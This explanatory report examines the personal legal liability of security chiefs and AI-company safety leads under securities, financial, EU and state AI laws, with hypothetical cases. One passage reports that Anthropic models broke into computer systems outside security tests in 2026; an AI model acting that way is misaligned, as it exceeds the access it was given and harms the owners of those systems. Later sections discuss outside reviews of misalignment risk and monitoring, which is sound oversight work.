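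Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general list of what companies must disclose, requires the yearly descriptions of risk management and board oversight. Companies must also describe the relevant expertise of the managers responsible, often the CISO.

A CISO supplies much of the information for both disclosures. Item 106 requires every public company to describe its security arrangements in an official filing, where a false claim is harder to dismiss as marketing for customers. The rules may therefore have increased the number of statements that could lead to a case like Brown's, even as the SEC became less inclined to bring one.

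Banking groups want the SEC to repeal both parts. In May 2025 five associations petitioned it to rescind Item 1.05, arguing in part that public disclosure conflicts with rules under which companies report incidents confidentially, according to LexBlog. A ransomware group tried to exploit the deadline in November 2023, a month before Item 1.05 took effect, by complaining to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack.

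In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K (File No. CLL-15)* (2026), the same associations also asked the SEC to rescind Item 106. They objected that no other type of risk has such detailed requirements, that naming the officers responsible for security helps attackers impersonate them, and that companies' descriptions have become so similar that investors learn little from them. If the SEC keeps Item 106, they want a narrower definition of an incident, because the present one includes unauthorized events that merely jeopardize a company's systems or information.

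The letter responded to a wider review of Regulation S-K, on which the SEC took comments until April 13, 2026, according to Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026). Both cybersecurity rules were still in force when the associations wrote. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* reports that lawyers expected less aggressive enforcement but still advised companies to disclose incidents accurately and on time. In November 2026 the SEC proposed changes to Regulation S-K's rules on executives' pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The SEC does not appear to have formally proposed repealing the cybersecurity rules.

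SIFMA and the other associations argue that repeal would not weaken investor protection, because companies would still have to disclose material risks under more general rules. Experience before 2023 gives some reason to doubt this. Only a small share of the breached companies in Gao's dissertation had notified the SEC, though many of the other breaches may have been too small to matter to investors.

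Repeal would also make CISOs harder to study, because companies' Item 106 disclosures are one of the few public sources on who CISOs report to.

It would not legalize false statements about security. The ban on securities fraud is separate from the disclosure rules, and no rule had required SolarWinds to post its Security Statement. The same ban applies to any company that sells securities, including an AI company that makes specific claims about how it tests its models for safety.

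### Candid internal writing

The SEC's cybersecurity cases caused "significant angst" among companies and security practitioners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* (2024). Critics often said the case against Brown punished people for writing honestly about weaknesses. A security team has to record weaknesses to fix them. If the SEC can later quote those records in a fraud case, staff may write less, soften their language or raise problems only in conversation. The company would then know less about its weaknesses and be less secure.

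The usual reply is that the fault lay in the public statement. The SEC accused Brown of fraud because the company's website contradicted his internal statement that access to critical systems was inappropriate, not because he made that internal statement. Marlow's claim about updating its servers shows how public statements and internal documents interact. In each case below, the updates actually take six months.

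| | The website claims that Marlow updates every server within a week | The website makes no claim about updates |
|---|---|---|
| The CISO records the delay in a memo | The claim is false, and the memo is strong evidence that the CISO knew | The memo contradicts nothing |
| Nobody records the delay | The claim is still false, but the CISO's knowledge is harder to prove | There is nothing to contradict |

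The reply is right that the wrong lies in the false claim on the website. If Marlow corrects it, the CISO can write as frankly as necessary. But the first column shows that the criticism has some force. While the false claim stays online, not writing the memo makes the CISO legally safer but the company less secure. A CISO who cannot get the marketing department to change the website therefore has a personal reason to keep quiet.

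Internal documents can also make a company look worse than it is. Security chiefs compete for money, so they naturally dwell on what is wrong when they ask for a larger budget. In 2018 Brown presented a slide warning that the current state of security left the company's critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". That could be a sober assessment, an argument for more staff or both. A lapse in one system does not prove that a general description of the company's practices was false. SolarWinds maintained that it had the controls it described and that the SEC had taken isolated problems out of context. A trial could have tested that explanation, but a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to read the documents in the SEC's favor.

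Staying silent also carries legal risks for a CISO. A CISO who records a weakness and asks for the public statement to be corrected has evidence of good faith if the company refuses. Without that record, the CISO would have to rely on the memories of colleagues, some of whom might have reasons to blame the CISO. The record would help much less if the CISO then approved the same false statement again.

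## Personal responsibility for a security failure itself

A manager can face personal consequences for a security failure without having hidden it or misled anyone about it. More people could be held responsible on this ground than for concealment or deceit, because every company has weaknesses and an honest CISO may still suffer a serious breach. However, regulators have rarely acted against individuals on this ground, and the best-documented cases concern a CIO and a chief executive.

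### A fine for a failed migration

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former CIO of the British bank TSB, over a failed change of IT systems (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023). The failure was not a cyberattack, but the same rule could apply to security failures.

TSB had been using the systems of Lloyds, its former parent. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, built a replacement. TSB moved most of its services to the new system over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

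About two weeks before the move, SABIS had sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the system was ready. The letter referred to confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, but some of those confirmations had not yet arrived. The PRA found that the letter and the confirmations partly described intentions or expectations rather than finished work.

Abarca nevertheless wrote in a memo recommending the move that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied TSB could rely on its letter. The board never saw the letter. Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' confirmations. He had also not made TSB formally reassess SABIS after problems with services that had moved earlier.

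The rule Abarca broke requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. A manager can break it without bad intent. The PRA acknowledged that Abarca had been instrumental in postponing TSB's move once, and that he had believed throughout that the bank would not go ahead until it was ready. It did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly, but it still concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a CIO in his position.

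The PRA based the fine on his income in the tax year before the breach of the rule ended:

fine = 15% × £777,357 = about £116,600

The PRA then reduced the fine by 30% because Abarca settled early, which left £81,620, or about a tenth of that year's income. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the findings. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million after a similar discount.

*PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, highlights the finding that Abarca should not have assured the board as he did. This case therefore also involved a statement, but his fault was failing to check it.

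A bank's CISO could make a similar mistake by telling the board that a cloud supplier is secure, relying only on the supplier's own letter. If intruders then stole customers' data through that supplier, the PRA could ask whether the CISO had taken reasonable steps. But this rule covers only people who hold a designated senior management function, and a CISO who reports to the CIO may not hold one.

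### A signature every April

New York's financial regulator requires a CISO's personal signature. The New York Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies that the state licenses. By April 15 each year, a company must submit one of two documents about the previous calendar year:

- A certification that it "materially complied" with the regulation, based on enough data and documentation to show this.
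- An acknowledgment that it did not. This must list every section the company failed to comply with, describe how far it fell short and say when it will fix the problem or confirm that it already has.

The company's highest-ranking executive and its CISO must both sign. If there is no CISO, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs instead. The company must keep the supporting records for five years, including records of any systems that needed material improvement.

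Suppose Marlow Freight owns a New York insurer with its own CISO. The regulation requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a security key, for anyone who uses the insurer's systems. The CISO may approve an equally secure alternative in writing and must review it at least once a year. In March the CISO discovers that 40 of the 2,000 staff accounts had neither multi-factor authentication nor an approved alternative for most of the previous year.

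The CISO and the chief executive must now decide whether the gap was material. It probably was if the 40 accounts could open every customer's file, but might not have been if they could open only non-sensitive information. According to JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again*, the regulator has accepted that a company that violated the regulation may still be able to certify material compliance.

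Whether a certification was false does not depend on whether the company suffered a breach. The certification section sets no separate penalty for the people who sign, but a CISO who signs while knowing of a serious gap has made a false statement to a regulator, so the case may involve deceit as well as a security failure.

The signature also gives the CISO some power. A CISO who has asked unsuccessfully for money to fix the 40 accounts can refuse to certify compliance, and the chief executive would then have to explain the gap to the regulator. This works only if the chief executive cannot easily replace the CISO with someone more willing to sign.

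### Management duties in the European Union

The EU's NIS2 directive places its main personal duties on a company's management body, which sits above the CISO. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* (2022) requires management bodies to approve their companies' security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Their members must take training so that they can identify risks and judge the company's security practices. EU countries must make it possible to hold management bodies liable when the company breaks its security obligations.

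The consolidated version of the same law, the *EU Directive on Cybersecurity* (2022), sets out the sanctions. It divides companies into "essential" and "important" ones, mainly by size and sector. For an essential company, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an important company, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%.

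The harshest personal measure is a temporary ban on managing the company. It applies only to essential companies outside public administration, and only after several steps:

1. The authority issues a warning, instruction or order, and this proves ineffective.
2. The authority sets a deadline for the company to fix the problem.
3. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can ask the competent body or court to bar a manager at the level of chief executive or legal representative from managing that company.
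4. The ban ends once the company has done what the authority required.

A chief executive cannot receive this ban simply because intruders broke in. It puts pressure on a company that ignores its regulator, and the European Union says its purpose is greater "effectiveness and dissuasiveness".

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that a separate liability provision covers both kinds of company. It applies to people who can represent the company, make decisions on its behalf or control it. Member states must ensure that these people have the power to make the company comply and can be held liable if they breach their duty to do so. A CISO who sits on the management body would probably be covered, while one who only advises it probably would not, although national laws may differ. Italy's law, for instance, allows the national authority to act against individuals, including members of management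 bodies, according to DLA Piper (2024).

Financial companies in the EU are also covered by a separate digital resilience law, DORA. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), it requires member states to provide for sanctions against members of management bodies for certain breaches of their cybersecurity duties. Under Germany's draft law at the time, the financial regulator could order a management body to stop a violation, and fines could reach €5 million.

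### An order that follows a chief executive

In the United States, the FTC took action against James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of the online alcohol marketplace Drizly, over a July 2020 breach in which an intruder stole data on about 2.5 million customers. Uber did not buy Drizly until the following year.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Drizly had given an executive access to its code on GitHub for a one-day event in 2018 and never removed it. The executive's account had a seven-character password that he also used elsewhere, and it did not use multi-factor authentication. An intruder got in with login details from an unrelated breach and found keys to Drizly's Amazon systems among the code. Drizly learned of the theft only from media reports that its customers' accounts were for sale.

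Drizly had an earlier warning in 2018, when an employee posted Amazon login details on a public GitHub page and outsiders used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. The FTC also pointed out that its 2018 complaint against Uber had publicized the danger of leaving such login details on GitHub.

The FTC held Rellas responsible because he had neither put reasonable security in place nor properly delegated the job. He had hired senior executives for finance, law, marketing and several other areas, but none for security.

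The complaint has two counts. The first, which does not depend on deceit, accuses Drizly of an unfair practice, meaning one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The second alleges that Drizly misled customers by claiming in its privacy policy that it used standard or commercially reasonable security, so the case concerned alleged deception as well as a security failure.

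The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2023, imposes no fine on Rellas but binds him for 10 years, even if he leaves Drizly. He must ensure within 180 days that any other business has a full security program if he is its majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security, and it handles personal information from at least 25,000 consumers. The program must include a qualified person in charge, a yearly report to the board or its equivalent, tests for weaknesses every four months and a simulated attack every year. Rellas neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

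The FTC rarely targets individual executives over data security, according to Axios' *FTC targets Drizly CEO in proposed order following 2020 data breach* (2022). Commissioner Christine Wilson supported the case against Drizly but not the one against its CEO, Rellas. She warned that such a broad standard could make the chief executives of most companies the FTC pursues personally liable, according to The Record's *FTC seeks action against Drizly and its CEO for cybersecurity failures*.

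Wilson's objection has some force, because almost every chief executive has authority over security. But the complaint describes a company that had no senior security executive and had already had an incident involving the same service. If the FTC kept to cases with facts like these, its standard would be narrower than she feared. The settlement leaves the standard's limits uncertain, because no court had to define them.

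### How often the person was a CISO

Only New York's regulation expressly places a personal obligation on the CISO.

| Example | Who is responsible | Ground | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSB | The CIO | Failure to take reasonable steps | Fine of £81,620 |
| New York | The highest-ranking executive and the CISO | Yearly duty to report on compliance | Personal signature on a statement to the regulator |
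| NIS2 | Management bodies and people with power over the company | Breach of duties to ensure compliance | Liability under national law; for chief executives of essential companies, a possible temporary ban |
| Drizly | The chief executive | Failure to provide or delegate reasonable security | Ten years of obligations at other companies |

Neither of the two individuals regulators penalized was a CISO. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and Drizly had no senior security executive for the FTC to accuse instead.

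No regulator appears to have announced a penalty against a CISO in 2025 or 2026 solely for weak security, but companies can impose their own penalties. In 2025 the Australian airline Qantas cut the annual bonuses of its chief executive and other senior executives by 15 percentage points after a breach that exposed data on 5.7 million customers. The board did not single out a security officer.

Public decisions may understate how often regulators examine individuals. In April 2022 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had 47 open investigations into people with senior management functions, according to Macfarlanes. That total covers every kind of misconduct in finance, so it does not show how many investigations concerned IT or security.

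### The argument for personal liability

Supporters of personal liability hope that it will make companies more secure. A company's fine falls mainly on its shareholders, and the manager who neglected security may already have moved to another job. The argument for making the manager pay has three premises:

1. The officer controls the risk.
2. The prospect of liability makes the officer work harder or more carefully to reduce it.
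3. The resulting improvement in security outweighs the harm from discouraging people from taking the job, speaking openly about weaknesses and keeping honest records.

All three need to hold for the officer in question. A chief executive may control the risk when a CISO does not.

### Does the officer control the risk?

A CISO can recommend that Marlow update its servers, but the CIO's staff install the updates and the chief executive decides how much to spend. Few CISOs in the IANS study influenced financial decisions, so the first premise is doubtful for many of them.

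Liability matched authority more closely in the two cases against individuals. TSB had formally made Abarca responsible for its relationship with SABIS, and Rellas could have hired a security executive. NIS2 goes further by requiring that the people it makes liable have the power to ensure compliance.

Boards seem to consider how much control executives had when deciding whether to dismiss them. Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng summarized their 2019 study of this for LSE. They took 348 companies from InformationWeek's yearly lists for 2008 to 2016, sorted breaches by cause, and checked whether each company's highest-ranking IT officer left.

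| Cause of the breach | Example | More CIO departures? | More chief executive departures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System deficiency, including hacking | Malicious software in a payment system | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal fraud | An employee sells confidential data | No | No |
| Human error | An employee loses a work laptop | No | Yes |

Chief financial officers were no more likely to leave after any of these. Banker and Feng conclude that executives take the blame for failures in duties they directly control.

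This is evidence of what boards did, so it is more useful than executives' opinions, but it has limits. Banker and Feng tried to isolate dismissals by excluding retirements, promotions, deaths and departures due to mergers, but the remaining departures still include CIOs who chose to take a job elsewhere. The categories also oversimplify what a CIO can control. A CIO cannot stop an employee from losing a laptop, but can have its contents encrypted so that a thief cannot read them. The study also did not cover CISOs, whom boards might treat differently.

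Even a CISO with full authority over defenses does not fully control whether a breach happens. Suppose half of all CISOs are careful and have a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. If regulators punished every CISO who had a serious breach, a third of those punished would be careful ones. This is a good reason to judge CISOs by the steps they took, as the PRA did, rather than by the outcome.

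### Does liability change effort?

The standard of liability also affects the officer's incentives. Suppose a precaution would reduce a bank's yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 8%. After one serious breach in 50, the regulator fines the responsible manager £81,620, as in Abarca's case. If it did so regardless of the manager's conduct, the precaution would reduce the manager's expected fine by:

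(10% − 8%) × 1/50 × £81,620 = about £33 a year

If the regulator fined only managers who had not taken the precaution, taking it would remove the whole expected fine:

10% × 1/50 × £81,620 = about £163 a year

The incentive is five times as strong under the second rule, because a manager who takes the precaution is safe even if the breach happens anyway. But it is still small. The threat of losing the job could matter much more. If the board dismissed the manager after half of all serious breaches, and dismissal cost the manager £200,000, the same precaution would be worth:

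(10% − 8%) × 1/2 × £200,000 = £2,000 a year

These probabilities are invented, and an official finding of misconduct can damage a career far more than the fine. But the example shows why occasional fines may add little to the pressure managers already feel.

CISOs already felt that pressure when Da Silva and Jensen interviewed them between October 2019 and July 2020, before the Uber conviction and the SEC's case against SolarWinds' security chief. One said it was "implicit with our role" that the CISO would lose the job if something went wrong. Another did not expect to "escape the spotlight" after a terrible failure. The interviewees doubted that they would keep their own jobs, but not that their companies would keep a security department.

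The interviews recorded the CISOs' expectations of dismissal, not actual dismissals. All 15 worked for publicly listed companies and identified as male, and CISOs who were worried about their position may have been more willing to take part. The interviews also did not measure whether this worry made anyone more careful.

Da Silva and Jensen suggest that insecurity can lead CISOs to protect themselves. They use the term "cyber sophistry" for self-serving conduct, such as presenting security as a mysterious art that only an expert can interpret. A company may find it harder to replace someone whose work seems mysterious than someone who follows a repeatable method. This is their interpretation of how CISOs spoke, but fear could plausibly change behavior in this way without improving security.

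Gao's weak evidence on pay and the speed of disclosure suggests that incentives may also affect how executives respond to a breach. But no published study appears to show that personal liability makes CISOs prevent more breaches, so the second premise remains untested.

### Recruitment, candor and records

Surveys on the drawbacks of liability mostly measure how CISOs feel. In the 2026 survey by Splunk, which sells security software, CISOs were more worried about liability than a year earlier, but a worried CISO may still take the next job, perhaps for higher pay. Counting rejected offers, resignations and unfilled posts would better test whether liability makes CISOs harder to recruit.

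CISOs may leave after about two years because of stress, a better offer or a dispute over money, so short tenures are not good evidence that liability drives them out either. To test that, researchers would need to compare departures before and after a new liability rule with departures at similar companies the rule does not cover. New York's regulation might allow this comparison, since it covers financial companies but not, for example, most manufacturers.

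A CISO who can be held personally responsible for a security failure may keep quiet about a weakness, or may put a warning in writing as evidence of good faith. Which is more likely probably depends on whether the regulator counts the warning in the CISO's favor or treats it mainly as proof that the CISO knew of the problem.

CISOs may also hide bad news to look better to the board, not only because they fear regulators. Many of the people Lowry and colleagues interviewed were concerned about this motive, and removing legal liability would not eliminate it.

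New York's regulation requires companies to keep records, which reduces the temptation to keep none. It also gives companies a way to admit that they did not comply. A company that fears an investigation may still decide that a serious gap is not material, and the officers who sign have a personal interest in that decision.

Compulsory paperwork can also become a substitute for security. At TSB, SABIS had supplied a letter and Abarca had signed a statement, but neither showed that the system was ready. The PRA's decision is useful here because the regulator penalized Abarca for relying on the letter without checking it. If regulators accepted any signed letter as a reasonable step, they would encourage managers to collect letters.

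Nobody has measured whether the extra effort that personal liability prompts outweighs these drawbacks. The case for liability is most convincing for executives who control money and staff, when they are judged on their conduct. It is weak for a CISO who warned about a problem but could not make the company fix it, and weaker still if the only evidence against the CISO is that a breach occurred.

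### Indemnification and insurance

An officer under investigation may need expensive lawyers long before anyone decides whether the officer did anything wrong. Indemnification is a company's commitment to pay an officer's legal costs and sometimes settlements or damages. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers many of the same costs. The insurer can pay the officer directly when the company cannot, for example because the company is bankrupt, or reimburse the company when it has already paid.

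Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, allows a company to indemnify people who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were not acting against its interests. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to believe their conduct was unlawful. The company can pay their lawyers as the case proceeds, usually in return for a promise to repay the money if they turn out not to qualify.

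A CISO may not have the same right as other executives to be reimbursed for legal expenses. Delaware requires companies to reimburse the legal expenses of directors and certain officers who successfully defend themselves. For conduct since 2021, those officers include the chief executive, chief financial officer and chief legal officer, but not the CISO as such. A CISO qualifies if the company's SEC filings name them among its highest-paid executives, or if they have agreed in writing to count as an officer for this purpose. The company can also promise similar protection in its bylaws or an employment contract.

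Whether D&O insurance covers a CISO depends on the policy. Many policies cover people whom the company has "duly elected or appointed" as directors or officers. A CISO whom the board formally appointed as an officer would probably qualify, but one whom the CIO hired as a senior manager might not. Many CISOs lack executive rank, so having "chief" in their title may not be enough. A company can remove the doubt by having its insurer name the CISO in the policy.

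Coverage can still run out, because the people a policy covers often share one limit. If Marlow has $10 million of insurance and defending its chief executive and directors costs $9 million, only $1 million remains for the CISO. The CISO and the chief executive may also need separate lawyers, because the CISO might want to argue that the chief executive ignored warnings.

Protecting officers weakens the argument for holding them liable. If the company or an insurer paid every fine, the manager in the bank example would expect to save nothing by taking the precaution, instead of £163. UK financial regulators therefore forbid firms to pay their managers' regulatory fines or insure them against those fines. Paying for a legal defense is easier to justify, because an officer who did nothing wrong may otherwise be unable to prove it.

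Neither arrangement protects an officer from prison, probation or a criminal record, though a company or insurer can pay for a lawyer. D&O policies commonly exclude deliberate crimes once a court has finally established them, and the insurer may then try to recover its defense costs. Delaware requires good faith for indemnification, which is hard for an officer to claim after a conviction that requires a corrupt purpose, as obstruction did in the Uber case.

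## Security and safety leads at AI companies

An AI company needs a CISO for the same reasons as any other company. It also needs people to keep its own models from doing harm, and the safety lead is in charge of that work. Either officer could hide an incident, approve a false statement or be blamed for a failure, so the legal cases about security chiefs matter to both.

### Two jobs that overlap

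A safety lead at an AI company protects people outside the company from its models, for example by testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive the people supervising it. Unlike a CISO, who protects the company and usually assumes that an attacker is a person, a safety lead has to consider that the model itself might act as an attacker.

The security lead's and safety lead's jobs overlap in protecting the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Preventing that theft is ordinary security work, but the safety lead's conclusions depend on it, because a filter on the company's chatbot doesn't stop someone running a stolen copy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among its defenses against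 misaligned models, along with sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed environment.

A single incident can also involve both jobs. During security tests in 2026, Anthropic models broke into computer systems outside the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better network settings could have kept the models off the internet, but would not have made them less willing to break in.

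### Who holds the posts

These posts change hands often, so the table dates each name to an appointment or a public identification.

| Company | Security lead | Safety lead | Known route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Vitaly Gudanets, CISO (2025) | Jared Kaplan, Responsible Scaling Officer (October 2024) | Under the 2024 policy, the company had to share decisions to release a model with the board |
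| OpenAI | Dane Stuckey, CISO (October 2024) | Saachi Jain, whom Reuters called safety chief (September 2026) | A Safety and Security Committee with power to delay releases |
| Google DeepMind | Four Flynn, vice president of security (2025) | Shared between a safety council under Shane Legg and a wider responsibility council (April 2025) | Not public |
| Meta | Guy Rosen, CISO (2022) | Not public | Not public for AI safety |
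| xAI | Not public | Not public; a 2025 framework mentions "risk owners" without naming them | Not public |

The companies publish little about whom these people report to. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta must describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity, but this requirement covers the whole corporation, not specifically its AI laboratory. Anthropic will have to do the same in its first annual report, in 2027. No similar rule requires a company to describe the safety lead's position.

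Anthropic's safety lead, Kaplan, may have unusual power as one of the company's seven co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, reports that a company organized by the co-founders receives 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

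When Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer, he was also Anthropic's chief science officer. He helped lead the research and also judged whether its results were too dangerous to release, a conflict of interest similar to that of a CIO who supervises security. He almost certainly had influence, but someone without a stake in the research might judge it more independently.

### Company duties and personal duties

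Four sets of rules now matter most, and the three written for AI place their duties on companies.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but the EU can enforce the law behind it | The company that signs | Under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
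| US securities rules | Binding on Anthropic as a listed company since November 2026 | The company, its directors, those who sign certain filings and anyone who commits fraud | No single maximum |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it brings in outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased model weights and how its internal governance ensures it follows the framework. Each must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

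The law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California Assembly analysis. But it requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. This gives the company a reason to promise less, as with SolarWinds' Security Statement.

SB 53 defines a developer as "a person" who has trained such a model, and in legal texts that word normally includes companies. A safety lead does not become the developer by supervising the training. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so an individual would need more than $500 million in revenue to face one. A $1 million penalty is small for a company like Anthropic, at less than a thousandth of 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand.

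New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the cap on penalties.

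Davis Polk explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and enforce parts of it, and that the state's attorney general can enforce others. The department already requires a CISO's signature every April, but the Act does not appear to require a similar signature from a safety lead. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the new office can make rules, so it might try to add that requirement.

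The EU code covers the safety lead's independence in the most detail. A signatory can meet its commitment on responsibility by having a board committee oversee the risks and a senior manager monitor how the company handles them. That manager must not also run the activities that create the risks, such as research and product development. This separation rests on the same argument as taking the CISO out of IT.

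Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to meet the AI Act's requirements, but it can show compliance in other ways.

When Anthropic went public, it became subject to the SEC's rules on incidents and annual reports. If a registration statement for a sale of its shares contains a material falsehood, buyers can also sue the company, every director and everyone who signed the statement, without proving intent. Individuals can avoid personal liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement. A CISO or safety lead who neither signs the statement nor sits on the board is normally outside this rule, but can still be liable for fraud.

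None of the three main federal bills on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Stolen weights during an inquiry

Tern Labs, a fictional AI company, has trained one of the world's most capable models. The FTC is investigating Tern's security and has asked in writing about every breach, including any that happens during the investigation. An intruder copies the model's weights. Tern's CISO pays the intruder to delete the copy, records the payment as a research fee and omits the theft from Tern's next answer to the FTC.

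This is close to what happened at Uber, and the AI-specific laws hardly matter. The CISO could face charges of obstruction and, if they knew the theft was a felony, misprision.

If California's attorney general were running the only inquiry, the charge of obstructing agency proceedings would fail, because that federal law covers only proceedings before federal agencies. Misprision would still be possible, and state law might cover the false record.

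Tern might not have to report the theft to California, because SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that also includes property damage.

| Rule | Must Tern report the theft? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if it results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
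| EU code, if Tern signed it | Yes, if the breach is serious | 5 days |
| SEC's rule, if Tern is listed | Yes, if the theft is material | 4 business days after Tern decides that it is |
| FTC's questions | Yes | When Tern answers |

A safety lead who learns of the theft and says nothing does not commit misprision by silence alone, and Tern's answer to the FTC may be someone else's job. But if the safety lead helps draft an answer stating that only Tern's staff can run the model without safeguards, they are in the same danger as the CISO.

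Tern could also put little trust in the intruder's promise to delete the weights, because it could not know whether the intruder had kept a copy. Anyone who obtained a copy could use it for years.

### A test that nobody ran

In its published framework, Tern says that before every release, specialists test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The specialists are late, Tern releases the model without the test, and the safety lead approves a public report stating that the specialists tested it.

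Tern violated California's SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general would not have to prove intent. The public report is a separate violation because the law bans materially false statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. Tern could owe up to $1 million for each violation, but the safety lead would owe the state nothing under this law.

Securities law poses a greater risk to the safety lead. In the SolarWinds case, the fraud claim survived because specific statements about existing practices contradicted what the security chief allegedly knew. The statement "Specialists tested this model in May" is just as specific. If Tern sells shares and investors would consider the test important, a safety lead who approved that statement knowing it was false could face a fraud case.

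If the safety lead believed a colleague who said the test had taken place, fraud would be hard to prove, because an honest mistake is neither deceit nor recklessness. SB 53 also excuses a false statement, but only if it was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances". TSB's former CIO was honest too, but his regulator still fined him for relying on a letter he had not checked. A company could likewise lose SB 53's exception if nobody asked to see the test results.

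Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk assessment, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content, and that it revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. The company's statements about the classifier during those months could have been wrong without being dishonest. Repeating such statements after staff discover a gap is much harder to excuse.

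### An outside check on a safety claim

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company ran a test than whether its models are safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardized claims that someone could clearly prove or disprove.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has nonetheless tried to check such claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed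 their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. These shortcomings matter for the next model because limited capability will no longer provide reassurance as models become more capable.

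Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led people who saw them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have been too confident in that monitoring. Boards have the same problem when a CISO decides what evidence they see.

METR has since gained better access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

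METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) used extensive private data to examine a different question, the risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

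An earlier review had more effect on Anthropic's own report. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, also took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

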